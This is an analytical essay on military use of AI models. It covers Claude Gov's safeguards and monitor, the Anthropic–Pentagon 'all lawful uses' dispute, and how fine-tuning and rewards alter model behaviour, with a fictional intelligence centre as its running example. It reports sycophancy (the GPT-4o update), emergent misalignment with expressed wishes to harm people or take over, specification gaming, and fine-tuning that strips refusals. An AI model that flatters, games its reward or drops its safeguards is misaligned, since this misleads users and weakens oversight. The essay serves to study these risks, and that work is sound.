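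Suppose on an average day 100 reports are red, 200 are amber and 2,700 are green, and 40 of the red ones turn out to be urgent. An analyst who assumed red reports were almost certainly urgent would be wrong about most of them, but she would learn this within a few weeks by reading them. No one opens the green reports, so if 1% of them are urgent, the centre misses 27 warnings a day without finding out.

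A report marked green may be routine. It may also be green because the message system cut off its end, or because the model refused to process a graphic description of a killing and the software recorded the missing score as zero. These cases look the same on the analyst's screen.

### Refusals and filters

Developers train their models to refuse some requests and add filters to block others. Both methods rely on the content of a request being a good guide to whether it is legitimate. A developer that serves the public has reason to be wary of questions about how a disease spreads through a city, but a public health official may need to ask them every day.

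In 2025 the commercial version of Claude refused some prompts from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC). The Northern District of California found that Anthropic, once it learned of the problem, worked promptly with its partners and the government to fix it. PJ Media's *Claude’s Ethical Limits Just Lost to Pentagon Procurement Law* (2026) mentions refusals of requests involving threat assessments, classified documents and intercepted material that described violence. PJ Media is a partisan site, and its article attributes the court's opinion to the judge who dissented, so its list needs confirmation.

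Users complain when a model refuses lawful work but have little reason to complain when it answers a question it should have refused, because they got what they asked for. An agency that adjusts its safeguards in response to complaints will therefore tend to loosen them, and its records will show satisfied users.

Anthropic developed the Claude Gov models partly in response to customer feedback. The Pentagon had been using them since March 2025, and SiliconANGLE (2025) reported their public announcement on 5 June. In *Claude Gov models for U.S. national security customers*, Anthropic promised models that "refuse less when engaging with classified information" and better understand intelligence documents, important languages and cybersecurity data. It said they had undergone the same rigorous safety testing as its other models.

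These statements are compatible, but models that undergo the same tests can get different results. A model that refuses less should score differently on a test of refusals, and someone has to decide whether the difference is acceptable. The announcement does not include the scores, the reasons for accepting them, or an explanation of how Anthropic reduced the refusals. The company calls these models custom, so it may have changed their parameters. If it did, Claude Gov is only partly an example of customization without retraining.

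The most detailed public account of Claude Gov's safeguards comes from Anthropic's lawsuit against the department, largely from a declaration by the company's head of public sector. The court treated the relevant facts as undisputed. The commercial version's safeguards detect harmful activity in real time and can sometimes intervene. On Claude Gov, a monitor gives prompts a risk score but cannot block them or change the model's behaviour, and Anthropic cannot see the scores. The scores are useful only if someone in the government reads them, and the court's order does not identify anyone who does.

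Claude Gov also has a looser usage policy, the contractual list of what customers may do with the model. By January 2026 the policy allowed analysis of foreign intelligence, offensive cyber operations and some intelligence collection. It still prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, but Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing these bans and could not directly see how the department used the model.

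Less is public about the versions of other companies' models on GenAI.mil. The Decoder's *Pentagon pushes AI companies to deploy unrestricted models on classified military networks*, which relays Reuters reporting, describes OpenAI's agreement in early 2026 to join the portal. The agreement lifted many of the usual usage restrictions but left some safeguards in place, and Google and xAI had made similar deals. The article does not list the lifted restrictions or the remaining safeguards. "Usage restrictions" could refer to contract terms, filters or both. The difference matters to a reviewer because contract terms, unlike filters, work only if people obey them.

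### The dispute over "all lawful purposes"

In autumn 2025 the Pentagon and Anthropic discussed adding Claude to GenAI.mil. The Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop all its usage restrictions and accept a term that allowed "all lawful uses". A Pentagon memorandum of January 2026 then required that term in the department's AI contracts. Anthropic agreed to drop most of the restrictions but kept the bans on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans.

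Anthropic defended the first ban by arguing that Claude could not yet carry out such warfare reliably and that a mistake could have grave consequences. On surveillance, it argued that AI enables kinds of monitoring that existing law was not written to address, so a promise to obey the law offered too little protection. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the limits were based on knowledge of how the models behave and fail. He repeatedly offered to help the department move to another supplier if it disagreed.

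The department replied that the law already sets the limits and that a supplier should not add its own. Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict* quotes the department's spokesman, Sean Parnell, as saying that it had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, which is illegal, or in autonomous weapons that operate without human involvement. The two sides were largely arguing over who should make the final decision. Emil Michael, who negotiated for the department, said Anthropic had proposed that officials call the company in real time to request an exception. He treated this as a claim to the right to approve operations, and a commander could reasonably object to making such a call during an attack. But if the department really had no interest in either use, accepting the bans would have meant giving up little beyond the principle that a supplier should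 not set limits.

Pete Hegseth, the secretary of war, gave Anthropic until 27 February 2026 to accept. He threatened to designate the company a "supply chain risk" or use the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide Claude without the restrictions. After Anthropic refused, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, and in early March Hegseth made the designation under two laws. Anthropic challenged these actions in two courts.

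In California, Judge Rita Lin ruled for Anthropic on 27 August. The law in that case concerns the risk that an "adversary" will sabotage or subvert a system, and she found no reason to suspect the company of planning this. She also found that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for criticising it in public. The day after Hegseth signed the designation, Michael wrote to the company that they were "very close" to an agreement, which Judge Lin thought hard to reconcile with a genuine fear of sabotage.

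The D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, ruled two to one for the government on 25 September. The law covers "any person", and the majority held that it applies based on what a company does, whatever its motive, according to Huamani's *Federal court says Pentagon can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* (2026). The majority found it reasonable to fear that Anthropic might design Claude to withhold functions the Pentagon considered necessary. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) explains that the dissenting judge, Karen LeCraft Henderson, read the law as also requiring malicious intent.

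The courts applied different laws and also disagreed about what had happened. Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* reports that the Washington majority attributed the exclusion to Anthropic's refusal of a contract term and saw no connection with its public advocacy. According to Steptoe, the majority also relied on evidence that the company had said a possible operation would breach its terms of use. Judge Lin, discussing what may be the same episode, found that an Anthropic executive had questioned a use of Claude, and that Amodei had assured the department before the designation that the company did not object to it.

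As of late November 2026, the Pentagon can exclude Claude from its systems and from contractors' work for it, while the California injunction still protects Anthropic against the broader measures. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). The government opposed the request on 18 November, arguing that the case raised no legal questions of broad significance (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to take the case because it has reversed pro-executive rulings in three major cases since 2018.

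### Who knows which safeguards changed

An overseer could not learn from either outcome how a particular copy of a model is set up. Its filters may be on or off whether the contract allows all lawful uses or imposes strict bans. The contract also does not settle what the model learned to refuse during training, so the model may refuse a request that the contract permits or carry out one that it forbids. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) notes that the government dropped its claim that Anthropic could manipulate Claude Gov after deployment, but that the Washington court considered it enough that Anthropic trains the model and could in theory supply updates.

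Neither Anthropic nor the department has complete information. Anthropic knows how it trained Claude Gov, but it cannot see the department's prompts or the monitor's risk scores. The department and its cloud providers test each new model before approving it, by giving it prompts that imitate real work and comparing its answers with those of earlier models and of people. Anthropic neither runs nor supervises these tests, and learns about the results only through the feedback it receives. An inspector general would need records from both Anthropic and the department to find out which safeguards had changed and what effect the changes had.

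The public knows about Claude Gov's monitor largely because a lawsuit led an Anthropic executive to describe it. The companies that replaced Anthropic have had no such dispute with the department, so no one has had as much reason to describe their safeguards. Michael warned in his memorandum justifying the designation that the department would be operating a "black box" that could contain hidden biases. The government later conceded that Claude was no riskier in itself than any other black-box model, so his warning applies equally to the models that replaced it.

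## Fine-tuning and its unintended effects

Michael's complaint about a "black box" applies most strongly to fine-tuning. A supervisor who regrets adding "Do not speculate" to a system prompt can find the line and delete it. Fine-tuning instead changes billions of parameters slightly, and nobody can tell from the new numbers how the model will behave. The agency can examine only the model's later behaviour and the goal it set for training, which is usually either a set of example answers to imitate or a reward that grades the model's answers.

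### Learning from example answers

In supervised fine-tuning, each training example contains a system prompt *s*, a user's request *u* and the answer *a* that the agency wants. Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, write the goal as finding the change Δ*θ* in the model's parameters *θ* that minimises this sum over all the examples:

Σ −log *p*(*a* | *s*, *u*; *θ* + Δ*θ*)

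Here *p* is the probability that the changed model gives the chosen answer to that prompt and request. The penalty, −log *p*, grows as the chosen answer becomes less likely, from about 0.1 when *p* is 90% to about 2.3 when *p* is 10%. The training program reduces the sum by making the chosen answers more likely.

At the fictional centre, *a* is the label "urgent" or "routine" that the contractor took from past analysts' decisions. Suppose that 100 of the 20,000 training reports came from the fishing port and that analysts forwarded two of them as urgent. If nothing in the text distinguishes those two, training has worked perfectly when the model gives every report from the port a 2% chance of being urgent, because that makes the sum smallest. By choosing these labels, the programme office committed itself to the judgement of whoever was on shift when the reports arrived.

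The sum also counts every example equally. If 12,000 of the reports are embassy cables and 50 are tips from a small allied service, a slight improvement on the cables can reduce the sum more than a large improvement on the tips. The contractor could give the tips extra weight, but somebody would have to decide how much.

The formula measures only the behaviour covered by the examples. The base model may have been good at admitting uncertainty or refusing dangerous requests, and training can change either behaviour if this happens to reduce the sum. The main limits on how far the model drifts are the length of the training and the learning rate, which sets how far each step moves the parameters. Recent experiments suggest that these two settings, which engineers usually treat as technical details, can determine whether a model's safeguards survive.

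### Learning from rewards

In reward-based training, or reinforcement learning, nobody has to write the right answer. The model produces answers, a person or a program grades them, and the training makes highly graded answers more likely. Developers of language models commonly maximise the average of the reward minus a penalty for departing from the starting model:

average of *r*(*x*, *y*) − *β* × KL(*π* ‖ *π*₀)

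In this formula, *x* is a request, *y* is the model's answer and *r* is the reward for that answer. The model in training is *π*, and *π*₀ is the model before training. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how much the two differ. It is the average, over the new model's answers, of log(*π*(*y* | *x*) / *π*₀(*y* | *x*)). It equals zero if the two models behave identically, and it grows as the new model gives more of the answers that the old one rarely gave. The number *β* sets how heavily training penalises this difference.

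An agency that trains a model this way has to choose the reward, the requests the model practises on, and *β*. It also accepts the starting model as a standard of good behaviour, because the penalty pulls the new model back towards it wherever the reward doesn't favour one response over another. If the developer taught the starting model to play down reports from anonymous sources, the penalty will help preserve that habit.

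In theory, the best solution multiplies the starting probability of each answer by exp(*r*/*β*) and then rescales the results to add up to one, so the same reward changes the model more when *β* is smaller. Suppose the centre gives its assistant one point for every rating that no analyst overturns. Analysts often overturn "urgent" when they cannot confirm a report, but they never overturn "routine", because they do not open routine reports. For a vague warning from the port, "urgent" therefore earns nothing and "routine" earns a point. Before training, the model would have called this report urgent 90% of the time and routine 10% of the time. Training raises the chance of "routine" to 23% with *β* at 1, and to 86% with *β* at 0.25. The choice of *β* can therefore make the assistant rate most such warnings as routine, even though nobody at the centre decided that the port was unimportant.

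Researchers call it specification gaming when a model earns a high reward in a way its designers did not want. The easily confirmed, low-value targets that Rosen and Anderson-Samways describe would be an example. A reward can also work well in training exercises and fail later. They give the example of a system rewarded for decisions "coherent with existing doctrine" that then faces an enemy whose irregular tactics were not in the exercises. They also warn of sycophancy, in which a model tells its users what they want to hear. A sycophantic planning tool might give a low estimate of civilian deaths because a higher one would complicate the mission.

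### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released a sycophantic update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI began to withdraw it three days later and explained the failure the following week in its review, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*.

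According to the review, the update combined several changes, including a new reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons users press after an answer. Users sometimes prefer agreement to accuracy, so this reward favored agreement. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its primary reward, which had been limiting sycophancy. In the formula, *r* was a weighted sum of several rewards, so adding one reduced the influence of the others.

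The new version did well in OpenAI's automated evaluations, and the small group of users who tried it before the full release seemed to like it. Some of the company's expert testers reported that its behaviour "felt" slightly off, though none had named sycophancy as the problem. OpenAI's release process had no evaluation that measured sycophancy, so the testers' impression was the only evidence against the good results. The company released the update and later called this the wrong decision.

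The user trial could not have exposed the fault because it measured approval, as the new reward did. An agency would repeat the mistake if it rewarded an assistant for pleasing analysts and then asked those analysts whether they were satisfied. Michael's remark to Vincent that Maven's users liked ChatGPT better than Claude is also evidence of approval, which may reflect better answers or more agreeable ones.

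In the review, a company describes its own error, and it is tentative about the cause. But the review does show that an experienced developer can choose a reasonable reward, run its usual tests and still release a model it has to withdraw. ChatGPT's users noticed the change quickly because there were so many of them and the flattery was crude. A planning staff of forty might just have thought the new version was easier to work with.

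### Harmless examples and weaker safeguards

Supervised fine-tuning can weaken a model's safeguards even if every training example is harmless. In 2023, Qi and colleagues tested this on Meta's Llama-2-7b-Chat, whose parameters are public, and OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo, which they could fine-tune only through the company's service. Both companies had already trained their models to refuse harmful requests. The researchers wrote 330 harmful instructions, 30 for each of 11 uses that the two companies' policies prohibited. GPT-4 graded each model's responses before and after fine-tuning, scoring their harmfulness from 1 to 5.

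Some of their training sets were ordinary collections of helpful answers, such as Alpaca and Dolly, which many developers used at the time. After training on these, both models complied with more of the harmful instructions. Safety declined less than after training on harmful examples, but nobody had intended it to decline. The researchers suggest that the model may partly forget its earlier safety training, or that training only for helpfulness may shift the balance the developer had struck between helping and refusing.

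Later work has supported the finding, although both models are now obsolete and developers have had three years to improve their defences. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) cites a 2025 study by Rim and colleagues in which harmless fine-tuning raised the rate of harmful responses by 6.51% in standard "dense" models. An effect of that size would be easy to miss in a test of twenty prompts.

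In another experiment, closer to what a military customer might want, Qi and colleagues wrote ten examples that taught models to put obedience to the user first. The examples contained nothing toxic, so a filter for harmful training data would have passed them. After training on them, both models complied with almost any harmful instruction. The result indicates that a small, clean-looking dataset can have this effect, but the researchers designed the examples to defeat the safeguards, so a typical dataset may not.

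This experiment is relevant because of the Pentagon's interest in a model with "minimal refusal rates", although it is disputed whether the signed contract contains that phrase. Biddle (2026), in *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No*, traces the phrase to an updated version of OpenAI's contract. The Intercept had asked only for final contracts, and none of the documents it received were marked as drafts. A government lawyer confirmed that the updated version was the signed one but withdrew the confirmation hours later. OpenAI says the department proposed the phrase in a draft and removed it when the company objected, so even on OpenAI's account the department wanted such a model. A department representative also said that no active contract contains the phrase, according to TechRadar's *Pentagon wanted an OpenAI system with fewer refusals*, but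 OpenAI has not published the full agreement.

A developer could meet that wish by fine-tuning the model on a few thousand summaries of intercepted calls about violence. This would make such summaries more likely, but its effects would not be limited to them. The model might also become more likely to help with requests that the department itself considers unlawful. Schreiber and Goldstein describe a more extreme hypothetical, in which a defence ministry trains a model to refuse less and ends up with one that deceives its users and sabotages systems. They ran no experiment on refusals, and their concern comes from a different line of research, which began with computer code.

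### Narrow training and broad misbehaviour

Betley and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Misalignment*, fine-tuned GPT-4o on examples in which the assistant supplied code with security flaws. When they then asked the model about subjects unrelated to programming, some of its answers expressed a willingness to harm people or a wish to take over the world, neither of which appeared in the training examples. A second copy, trained on secure code, did not give such answers. The researchers called the effect emergent misalignment, where "misalignment" means behaviour at odds with what a model's developers and users intend.

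The best-known figure from the study overstates how common the behaviour was. The model gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time on eight questions that the researchers selected afterwards because the answers were interesting. On 48 questions fixed in advance, the rate was 6%. An agency could hardly accept 6% either, but a brief trial would probably not reveal the problem.

Schreiber and Goldstein ran a much larger test on GPT-4o and 12 models with public parameters. They trained one copy of each of the 12 on about 5,400 examples of insecure code and another copy on secure code, to separate the effect of the bad examples from the effect of fine-tuning in general. They gave each model 240 unfinished sentences instead of questions, and another AI model graded the completions from 0 to 10. The copy of DeepSeek-V3.1 trained on secure code completed "If someone betrayed me after I trusted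 them, I would" with "end the friendship", while the copy trained on insecure code described tracking the person down with a gun. A second AI grader agreed only moderately with the first, so small differences between models mean little.

GPT-4o again became misaligned. Its rate of bad answers rose by 23.1 percentage points on a test of deception and by 13.4 points on the unfinished sentences. Among the other 12 models, only DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B showed the effect in both training runs. Three more showed it in only one. The two runs used the same examples and differed only in their seed, the number that fixes the random choices made during training. A reviewer with the complete training set could not have predicted the result for those three models, and would have had to test the particular copy that the agency meant to use.

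Larger models were more susceptible to misalignment, with a correlation of 0.67, and the models that showed it consistently all had more than 200 billion parameters. Companies rarely publish the size of their best models, but the ones on the Pentagon's classified networks are probably in that range. Models that began with better behaviour also deteriorated more, which is a concern for an agency that chooses a base model for its good safety record. The researchers caution that such models may be more sensitive to fine-tuning of any kind.

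Their most useful result is that the models learned to write insecure code early in training and became misaligned later. The researchers found this by saving copies of each model at intervals during the 40 or so training steps. In one run, DeepSeek-V3.1 had acquired 93% of the skill by step 8 and was still behaving normally, but its behaviour then deteriorated sharply. In five of the seven runs that produced misalignment, stopping training before the misalignment appeared would have kept at least 90% of the skill. In the other two, it would have kept 75% and 87%. OpenAI's service did not let the researchers save intermediate copies of GPT-4o, so they cut the learning rate to 3% of its usual value. This removed about three quarters of the misalignment and kept almost 98% of the skill.

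The researchers conclude that this misalignment is an avoidable result of overtraining. "Overtraining" may be misleading, because each model saw the examples only once, and a contractor might well plan two or three passes. The last safe step also varied from 8 to 36, depending on the model and the run, so the contractor could not use a fixed rule to decide when to stop. The researchers found each stopping point by comparing the model with its secure counterpart. The contractor at the fictional centre watches only a graph of how closely the assistant agrees with past analysts, which would keep rising after the last safe step.

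Fine-tuning on data other than insecure code can also cause broad misalignment. Schreiber and Goldstein describe work by Chua and colleagues (2025) in which bad medical and security advice produced a stronger effect than code did. They also cite Taylor and colleagues (2025), who found that examples of reward hacking (also called specification gaming) could cause broad misalignment even when the examples contained nothing harmful. The effect was weak or absent in the smaller Qwen models that Taylor and colleagues tried. If the finding holds for larger models and real tasks, a badly chosen reward could do more damage than its designers expect. The fictional assistant, having earned points by calling reports routine, might also start to misstate its confidence or hide its errors.

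Traits can also pass between models through data that seems unrelated to them. In *Subliminal Learning*, Cloud and colleagues (2025) gave one model a trait, had it generate data such as lists of numbers, and trained a second model on this output. The second model acquired the trait, although a person reading the numbers would have found no sign of it. The effect generally appeared only when both models came from the same base model. Contractors often use one copy of a model to write training examples for another because real examples are scarce or secret, so they could meet this condition without noticing. Reading the examples would then be a poor safeguard, and a reviewer would need to know which model wrote them. Someone with access to the training data could also cause such changes on purpose.

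### Extreme datasets and reversible effects

A defence contractor could fairly object that nobody in government would train a model on thousands of flawed programs. The experiments used datasets in which every example was bad, whereas an agency's examples come from professionals doing their jobs. Even with such data, most of the models Schreiber and Goldstein tested did not become consistently misaligned. If something did go wrong, the contractor could stop training earlier, retrain the model or return to the previous version.

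Some of the newest research supports this. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) trained models on bad and good examples in alternating cycles. They reproduced emergent misalignment but found that it depended heavily on superficial features of the data, and they consider the evidence for it less robust than earlier papers claimed. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) describe the effect as broad but uneven, because some questions draw much worse answers than others. A model that threatens people in answer to one question in twenty is strange and unreliable, but that falls short of being a hostile agent inside the Pentagon.

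But Rao and colleagues' result also weakens the contractor's claim that the damage is easy to undo. Earlier studies had reported that a little training on good examples quickly restored a model's behaviour. When Rao and colleagues accounted for differences in response length, most of this rapid recovery disappeared. Their finding also raises a practical problem, because contractors routinely make superficial changes to data, such as shortening answers, standardising the format and removing duplicates. If such edits can determine whether a model becomes misaligned, a contractor could turn a safe dataset into an unsafe one while tidying it.

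The evidence on prevention is mixed too. Zhang and colleagues tried different learning schedules for one narrow task and found none that gave clearly better general behaviour while fitting the training examples equally well. This is consistent with the case for stopping training early, since a model stopped early fits its examples slightly less well. But it suggests that safety requires giving up some performance, and someone at the agency would have to agree to that. Early stopping may also leave a model vulnerable to hostile prompts. When Schreiber and Goldstein used such prompts on a copy of Qwen3-235B whose training they had stopped in time, it behaved much like the fully trained one.

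Detecting misalignment from a model's internal activity would spare engineers from having to think of the right test question. Some researchers have found similar patterns of activity in separately fine-tuned models that became misaligned, and have changed the models' behaviour by altering those patterns. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) treats it as an open question whether the same components produce the misbehaviour in each model. Rao and colleagues found that some of the internal signs reported earlier did not consistently accompany bad behaviour. Zhang and colleagues are more hopeful because they could predict, with some success, which questions a model would answer badly after fine-tuning from its internal activity beforehand. None of these findings yet gives an agency a reliable way to detect misalignment.

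The objection therefore holds for the most dramatic results but is much weaker against the others. Alpaca and Dolly were not extreme datasets, and the buttons in ChatGPT were an ordinary source of feedback. An agency that fine-tunes a current model should probably not expect threats of violence, but it should expect small, unintended changes in behaviour, perhaps in how often the model refuses, hedges or agrees. A regression test can catch such a change only if someone thought to measure that behaviour beforehand. The agency can quickly return to the old version, but only once someone has noticed the change.

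### Training on classified data

These risks would take a new form if the Pentagon trained models on classified data. The Decoder's *Pentagon plans to let AI companies train models on classified data* relays a report by MIT Technology Review, which cited a US defence official. Commercial models on classified networks could read secret documents to answer questions, but had not been trained on them. Under the plan, a company would train a copy of its model on classified material in an accredited data centre. The Pentagon would still own the data, and company employees would see it only rarely and with a security clearance. The official said the Pentagon would first use unclassified data, such as commercial satellite images, to see how well the trained models performed.

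Engadget's *The Defense Department reportedly plans to train AI models* suggests that such a model could give more accurate answers about situations that resemble past events the public never learned of. A commercial model is trained on newspapers and memoirs about an insurgency, but one trained on twenty years of field reports might recognise early signs of an ambush that no newspaper described.

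Intelligence agencies, however, limit the damage from any leak by dividing their secrets into compartments and admitting only people who need to know. Brian Raymond, a former CIA analyst, gives the example of an analyst who works on Iraq and should not see what secret sources say about Chinese military technology. If her AI assistant was trained on all the agency's secrets, she could ask it for those sources' real names. "Compartmentalization goes out the window," he told German (2026), in *These startups are racing to make AI safe*. Raymond now runs a company that sells an alternative, so he has a commercial interest in the argument, but the training formula supports it. Every document contributes to the same sum, and the program finds a single Δ*θ* for all of them. No part of Δ*θ* contains only the reports on China, so an administrator cannot block access to those reports alone when the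 Iraq analyst logs in.

The model would not necessarily recite every file. A fact that appears in one document among millions may leave almost no trace, while the model is much more likely to reproduce one that recurs in hundreds. But the agency would not know in advance which secrets the model could reproduce. Testers could question it for a month without extracting a source's name, and an analyst might then obtain the name with a question the testers had not tried.

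The department could respond in several ways, each with drawbacks. It could restrict the model to people cleared for everything in its training data, but that would exclude most of the analysts it was meant to help. It could filter the answers, but the filter would have to detect a secret in a paraphrase or a hint, and would itself have to contain the secret. It could train a separate model for each set of permissions, but ten compartments alone have 1,023 possible combinations, and a model trained on only one compartment would miss the connections between compartments that made the idea attractive. Engineers could instead train a small set of extra parameters for each compartment and load only the sets for compartments the user is cleared to see. They would then have to test the sets in combination, since safeguards that work with one set loaded may fail when a second is added.

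Retrieval avoids most of these problems. The companies that German describes keep secret documents in separate libraries, search only the libraries that a user has clearance to read, and pass the results to a commercial model that has never been trained on them. Many of these systems also delete questions and answers when a session ends. An administrator can withdraw a document from a library in seconds, whereas removing its influence from a trained model may require retraining it. Retrieval still has the weaknesses that the fictional centre discovered, and it cannot teach a model how ambushes generally develop. Emily Harding, another former CIA analyst, described the dilemma to German: "Feed it enough, it knows too much." She added that it cannot do its job if you feed it too little.

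The planned trial with commercial satellite images would reveal little about this problem, though it could establish that training on military data makes a model more useful. The images contain no compartmented information, informants' names or analysts' habits, so the model could pass without anyone learning whether it keeps secrets from different compartments separate or whether its refusals have weakened.

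Secrecy would also widen the gap between what the developer and the agency know, because few of the developer's engineers would see the classified examples. Schreiber and Goldstein's results suggest that side effects depend on the model, the data, the length of training and the random seed, so either group might check only the information it has and find nothing wrong.

The agency would have to repeat the fine-tuning whenever it changed base models, because the weight changes (Δ*θ*) found for one model generally do not work on another. It could keep using an ageing model already trained on its secret data, or it could train each replacement on that data with a new random seed and run a new set of tests for leaks and lost safeguards.

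## What a validation result shows

When an agency retrains a model, the officials who decide whether the new version is fit to use usually read its test results and rarely examine the model themselves. At the fictional intelligence centre, those results were summarised in one number, the report-ranking assistant's 94% agreement with past analysts. The contractor calculated that number correctly, but could have produced a much higher or lower one by testing the same assistant in another reasonable way.

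### The choices behind a score

The table lists the main choices behind the assistant's score.

| Choice | What the centre chose | What this can hide |
|---|---|---|
| Test data | Old reports from its own archive | New senders, places and subjects |
| Conditions | Complete reports, straight from the archive | The message system that cuts off long reports |
| Metric | Share of reports on which the assistant and past analysts agree | Misses among the few urgent reports |
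| Comparison with unaided humans | None | Whether analysts would do better alone |
| Operators | None took part | How analysts react to a red or green mark |
| Acceptance threshold | 90% | How much harm the other 10% could do |
| Who chose | The contractor, with the programme office's approval | Assumptions that both of them share |

The metric alone can make a useless system look good. Suppose the test contained 1,000 reports, of which 50 were urgent. A program that called every report routine would agree with the analysts 95% of the time, more often than the assistant did, but would miss every urgent report. Testers can guard against this by reporting *recall*, the share of urgent reports that the system flags (zero for this program), and *precision*, the share of its flags that are right.

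An unexplained claim of "accuracy" could refer to any of these measures. Trajectory Magazine's *Operationalizing Project Maven* reports that Maven's first algorithm was about 80% accurate a week after combat trials began. But *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare*, Kraus's (2026) review of a book on Maven by the reporter Katrina Manson, says that the early detections were wrong more than half the time. The two accounts may concern different sites, but both could also be true of a single system. For example, a system that found 80 of the 100 vehicles in some footage and also marked 100 patches of scrub as vehicles would have 80% recall and 44% precision.

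Comparisons with people need the same care. In January 2026 the US Air Force announced the results of DASH 3, an experiment in which people and software drew up courses of action for a battle. The Air Force's *Human-machine teaming in battle management* reports that people typically took around 19 minutes, and 48% of their options were viable and tactically valid. The software took less than a minute, and the best machine solutions reached 97%. This result is impressive, but it compares the best machine performance with typical human performance. An agency that tries several systems and reports the winner's score will usually overstate how well that system will do next time, because part of its lead was luck. Breaking Defense (2026) contrasted the result with other recent Air Force tests, in which experimental planning algorithms made subtle errors.

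Some specialists would not use human performance as the pass mark. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (Khlaaf and Myers West, 2025) argues that an average human score is a poor guide to whether an AI system is safe, because AI systems fail in ways that are unpredictably different from human failures. For example, a model might miss 5% of warnings, as an average analyst might, but its misses could include every warning from one port. A commander choosing between the software and her existing staff needs the comparison to see which makes fewer mistakes, but she still has to decide whether the remaining mistakes are tolerable.

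Khlaaf and Myers West take their view of who should make that decision from Chauncey Starr, an engineer who developed early methods of risk analysis for nuclear power. Starr thought that in a democracy, technical experts should estimate a risk and society's decision-makers should decide how much of it to accept. Military AI often departs from this division of labour. Toh and Ayoub report that the Pentagon relied on Scale AI, which supplies it with language models, to develop a framework for testing military uses of such models, and that industry leaders want "more mature vendors" to certify their own software. Hegseth has also halved the staff of the office that oversees operational tests. Relying on suppliers for testing is a concern even when they are honest, because their engineers know what their product does well and think of tests for that first.

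### Distribution shift

An overall accuracy score is the average of a system's accuracy in each test condition, weighted by that condition's share of the test cases. Accuracy can therefore fall in use, even if nobody changes the system, when a difficult condition becomes more common or a condition appears that the test did not include. *Distribution shift* is the general term for a difference between the data used to train or test a system and the data it receives in use.

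The best-known military example became public in December 2021, when Air & Space Forces Magazine (2021) and other outlets reported remarks by Major General Daniel Simpson, a senior Air Force intelligence official. Defense One's *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate* describes how engineers gave an experimental target-recognition program data from a sensor that looked for a single surface-to-surface missile from an oblique angle. They then gave it data from another sensor, which looked for several missiles from almost directly above. Simpson said the program "was accurate maybe about 25 percent of the time".

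The 90% in the headline was the program's confidence in its answers, not a score from an earlier test. This is more worrying than a simple fall in accuracy, because a program's confidence comes from the same training data as its answers, so an operator watching the confidence figure would have had no warning that anything was wrong. The evidence is thin, however. "Maybe about 25 percent" is a general's recollection, and Simpson did not give the number of images. The sensor and the number of missiles changed along with the angle, so the test cannot show how much of the failure was due to the angle alone, although people usually attribute the failure to it.

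A shortage of pictures makes this kind of failure hard to prevent. Developers can film more pedestrians to train a driverless car, but they cannot easily photograph Russian or Chinese missiles from every side. Military archives may contain a lot of overhead imagery but very little else. Developers increasingly fill the gaps with artificial images made from real ones, but this helps only if they know which views are missing.

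The Maven figures that Bloomberg reported in 2024 are also old by AI standards. Toh and Ayoub write that the software correctly identified a tank about 60% of the time in near-perfect conditions and 30% of the time when snow was falling, while soldiers managed 84%. *Maven, a system that analyzes satellite data to identify targets* gives the same 60% and 84% for objects in general, and adds that the training data favoured deserts. Neither account gives the soldiers' score in snow, and the two differ enough that a reviewer would want the original test report before relying on either.

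Even so, the figures show how much a score depends on the test conditions. If one test picture in ten had shown snow, Maven would have scored 57%. In a winter campaign where eight pictures in ten showed snow, the same software would have scored 36%. An official who saw only the 57% would have had no reason to expect the lower score.

*Point, click, destroy*, another review of Manson's book, gives a similar example. Models that succeeded 70% of the time in Afghanistan succeeded only 30% of the time in the Philippines, where people walked in front of green jungle instead of dusty yellow ground. The models had apparently learned to pick out people partly by their contrast with the desert, and testing them in the desert could not have revealed this.

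Retraining can adapt a model to changed conditions once somebody has noticed the change. In *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine* (Bateman and Manson, 2026), Manson recalls that when Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, Maven's algorithms were not adapted to snow or tanks. American staff collected more satellite images and asked technology companies to retrain the algorithms overnight, using pictures of the long column of tanks outside Kyiv. The software then began to find targets. Manson also says that automatic target recognition on board drones had not yet succeeded, although in 2025 officials showed the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff that algorithms could sometimes recognise a Chinese destroyer. No accuracy score for Maven in 2026 appears to be public, so outsiders cannot tell how much it has improved on the 2024 figures.

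Large language models are trained on far more varied material than these image programs. The Modern War Institute (2026) argued in January that machine-learning algorithms reliably identify patterns only when the environment matches their training. That is probably too strong for the newest language models, but they have blind spots too. Toh and Ayoub warn that such models may misread sarcasm or miss a threat in coded language, particularly in languages other than English. At the fictional centre, the people who bring weapons through the fishing port might start to call them "engine parts". The assistant has processed thousands of innocent reports about engine parts, so it might miss the weapons, but its score on the archive would not change.

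### Different models with the same score

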